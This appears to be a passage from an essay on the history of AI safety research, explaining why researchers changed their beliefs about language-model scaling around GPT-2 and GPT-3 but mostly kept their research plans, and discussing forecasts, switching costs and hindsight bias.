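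However, in mid-2020 people mostly changed their minds about what GPT-3 could do. The cost argument also gave safety researchers little reason to ignore deep learning. Carey had thought the trend could last up to ten years, and if growth is limited after that, AGI comes either fairly early or much later. Paul Christiano had argued in 2016 that work on known methods was most valuable if AGI came early. Someone who accepted both arguments could have thought AGI less likely in the 2020s and still worked on neural networks.

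### The expectation that AGI would come from games

Many researchers expected the most capable systems to be agents that learned by trial and error, as in Go and Dota 2, so they would have taken scale seriously but looked for its effects in games. Several accounts fit this. Shah recalled in 2023 that OpenAI Five, the Dota system of June 2018, had astonished him, particularly because its methods were so simple. He thought about it for months, and by mid-2019 he had reached roughly the views he held in 2023. Christiano recalled that in 2018 and 2019 he mainly expected something like AlphaZero, with reinforcement learning using most of the compute. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman had also seen competition between agents as the likely route to AGI.

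This expectation influenced the problems researchers chose. In 2019 Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov wrote about a household robot that might break things while cleaning because the people who wrote its reward had forgotten to mention them. An agent that maximises a score and starts with no idea of what people value naturally has this problem. A large language model learns much about ordinary preferences from text, so a developer who starts with one has less to specify. Researchers working on the robot problem at the time had little reason to think that a better text predictor would affect it.

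The expectation was only partly wrong, because developers have since used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, though they started from models that had already learned from text. Safety researchers had also begun to work with language before GPT-3. Christiano says that by 2017 he expected training from human preferences to work well on language models, and he helped apply it to GPT-2 in 2019.

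### Methods for any architecture, and the cost of switching

Other researchers saw no need to commit to one route to AGI. If their methods did not depend on architecture, evidence about scale could have changed their forecasts without changing their work. Writing from the time supports this explanation better than any other. Christiano said his ideas depended little on the type of network, MIRI's theory covered agents of any size, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote about learning systems in general.

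Working on general theory was a sensible hedge against picking the wrong AI design. One forum user later imagined a safety group founded in 2010 to align the best AI designs of that year. Much of its work would have been useless once deep learning took over, and the group might have been ridiculed by 2015.

MIRI moved towards Transformers after GPT-3, so its earlier research had not been equally useful for every architecture, as Nate Soares had acknowledged in 2018. MIRI had avoided tying that research to a particular architecture partly because it was betting that deep learning would not be the first approach to produce advanced AI.

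Changing fields was also expensive. In 2020 one forum user suggested that a researcher who switched to current methods might work at 0.6 of their usual productivity for a long time. Suppose that work on known methods helps only if AGI comes from known methods, that other work helps only if it does not, and that both are otherwise equally valuable. If p is the probability that known methods lead to AGI, switching pays only when

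0.6p > 1 − p

which means p must be above 62.5%. Christiano's 10% was enough to justify recruiting new people to the subject, but under these assumptions it would not have justified retraining someone who already worked on something else.

Shah, for example, recalled continuing some projects after their original motivation had weakened, partly because he liked to finish what he started and partly because he had a doctoral thesis to write. Researchers also had little time to change their plans, since GPT-3 appeared 15 months after GPT-2 and four months after OpenAI's scaling formulas, both short periods compared with a doctorate.

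### Expert criticism, engineers' papers and private beliefs

Gary Marcus and other critics may have made scaling look naive. Shah says that early on he considered generalization a key weakness of deep learning and did not expect the standard methods to reach AGI. But he had largely changed his mind before GPT-3, and his account does not suggest that he was deferring to authority. Safety researchers were also used to disagreeing with AI experts, because many experts dismissed their whole subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay warned readers not to rely on experts' confidence.

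Expert opinion may have had more effect on what safety researchers published. Shah had heard second-hand of a reviewer who called a paper technically solid but wanted to reject it because its motivation was AGI safety. If other researchers expected the same treatment, their conference papers, and any count of published topics, would understate how seriously they took AGI.

Safety researchers could evidently find technical papers when the results seemed important. They were discussing the GPT-3 paper within days, even though it was aimed at specialists, which was one of nostalgebraist's complaints. They had reacted almost as quickly to OpenAI's compute figures in 2018. So although most of the scaling papers were written for engineers, that may not explain why few safety researchers discussed Baidu's study, with its advice about datasets and chips.

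A better explanation is that OpenAI's confidence in scaling was private. Dario Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" memo was internal, and Sutskever's emails became public only years later. Christiano says his expectations for language models influenced discussions inside OpenAI but were not clear in his public writing. In February 2020 a journalist reported that OpenAI planned to train a system on text, images and other data with massive computing resources, and that its leaders thought this was the most promising route to AGI. OpenAI had kept its interns out of the meeting where it announced the project.

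Outsiders therefore had the measurements but didn't know how much the researchers behind them believed in them. Knowing this would have helped outsiders judge whether anyone was about to spend millions of dollars on the next step. But secrecy can't explain everything, since Gwern had no inside access and still made scaling the theme of a 2019 review.

### Safety researchers who did respond

Scaling was already part of the plan for safety researchers at OpenAI, who are a large exception to the claim that the field ignored it. Amodei, who had led OpenAI's safety team, co-wrote both the GPT-2 paper and the January 2020 scaling paper, and he and Christiano both worked on training GPT-2 from human preferences.

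Christiano also made private forecasts in autumn 2018, before GPT-2, and looked them up again in 2023. He had given a 7.5% chance that developers would create transformative AI by 2028 with reinforcement learning on short tasks, and another 7.5% chance that models would be capable enough by 2028 but would take five to ten more years to put to full use. A 15% chance of such capable models within ten years is substantial, but the 85% chance of other outcomes is consistent with keeping most of a research plan unchanged.

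Outside OpenAI, people responded mainly by changing their beliefs. One forum user noted in 2020 that "AI anxiety" first appeared in their diary on 3 June, with a link to Gwern's commentary on GPT-3. The user also complained that much safety work seemed designed for a hypothetical kind of AI instead of the kind companies were building. The complaint was fair for some of MIRI's work and the household-robot problems, but less so for debate or learning from human preferences.

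### Retrospective accounts

Gwern gives the harshest account in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that a few people, such as Hans Moravec and Sutskever, had a correct theory that most AI researchers treated as a fringe belief. Gwern accuses experts of confidently explaining why brute force would fail, making no numerical predictions, and learning nothing when they were wrong. Gwern also distinguishes OpenAI's belief from a weaker one at DeepMind, where researchers expected to need large models but also thought they had to invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind. Google Brain, in Gwern's view, was too focused on products to bet on scaling.

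These criticisms are mainly about AI researchers and their employers, not safety researchers. They describe the large laboratories fairly well. By late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Gwern knew of no comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size. But Gwern also admits having been highly sceptical of scaling when first interested in AI in 2004, when no known algorithm could make good use of large amounts of compute. Scepticism was reasonable then, and it is difficult to say when it stopped being so.

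*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a later forum post, argues that expecting anyone to single out large models trained on internet text before GPT-2 would have been asking a lot, but that by GPT-3 people should at least have seen the possibility. This timing fits the evidence, because in 2018 the same compute trend could have led to Dota agents, robots or language models. GPT-2 then showed that one text model could attempt many tasks and that larger versions did better.

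Others defend people who expected AGI to take a long time. The forum user who recalled the $1 trillion forecast argued that the public evidence had been consistent with long timelines, because OpenAI's doubling time was too short to last and its first rule for dividing a compute budget understated how much a developer could gain from the same compute. Another user replied that people who had predicted short timelines were right and deserved credit. The first user agreed, but saw little sense in giving those who had predicted long timelines credit for "being wrong for legible reasons". The accuracy of a single forecast is weak evidence about the quality of its reasoning.

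Some people also doubt that GPT-3 was much of a surprise. One forum commenter estimated from past Penn Treebank scores that GPT-3 arrived one or two years ahead of ordinary progress. That is reasonable for perplexity, but it leaves out few-shot learning, the result that most impressed Shah.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern complained in 2022 that within six months of GPT-3's cool reception, researchers were claiming to have predicted it. A commenter made a related accusation against nostalgebraist in 2020, asking what the blogger's experience would have predicted about a model with 175 billion parameters. Nobody had asked this until the results were out. nostalgebraist answered, correctly, that existing trends implied better scores and that few-shot learning would still do worse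 than fine-tuning on most tasks.

A forecast that a forum user posted in March 2019, a month after GPT-2, is more useful because it predates GPT-3. The user guessed that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, trained on about 400 gigabytes of text. It did appear in 2020, with 175 billion parameters and about 570 gigabytes of filtered text. The user also wrongly expected it to handle pictures, and predicted translation and text generation but not few-shot learning. A careful outsider could therefore use public evidence to predict the next model's size much better than its abilities.

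Even people who were right about scaling made mistakes about what would follow. In May 2022, Gwern expected large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its rivals soon followed. Gwern now calls this the most important wrong prediction in the essay and thinks nobody could have foreseen such a reaction.

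The same bias affects the explanations for safety researchers' behaviour. Shah and Christiano described their expectations about game-playing agents after language models had succeeded, although OpenAI's emails and its spending on Dota support their accounts. The evidence that many safety methods did not depend on scale is stronger because it comes from plans published between 2016 and 2019. Those methods' independence from scale and the difficulty of changing projects best explain why research plans stayed the same. The expectation of game-playing agents helps explain why results from language models seemed less urgent, and the gap between loss and abilities explains why GPT-3 had an effect that the formulas did not. Cost and OpenAI's private confidence probably mattered less, and there is little sign that deference to critics or the technical style of the papers made much difference.
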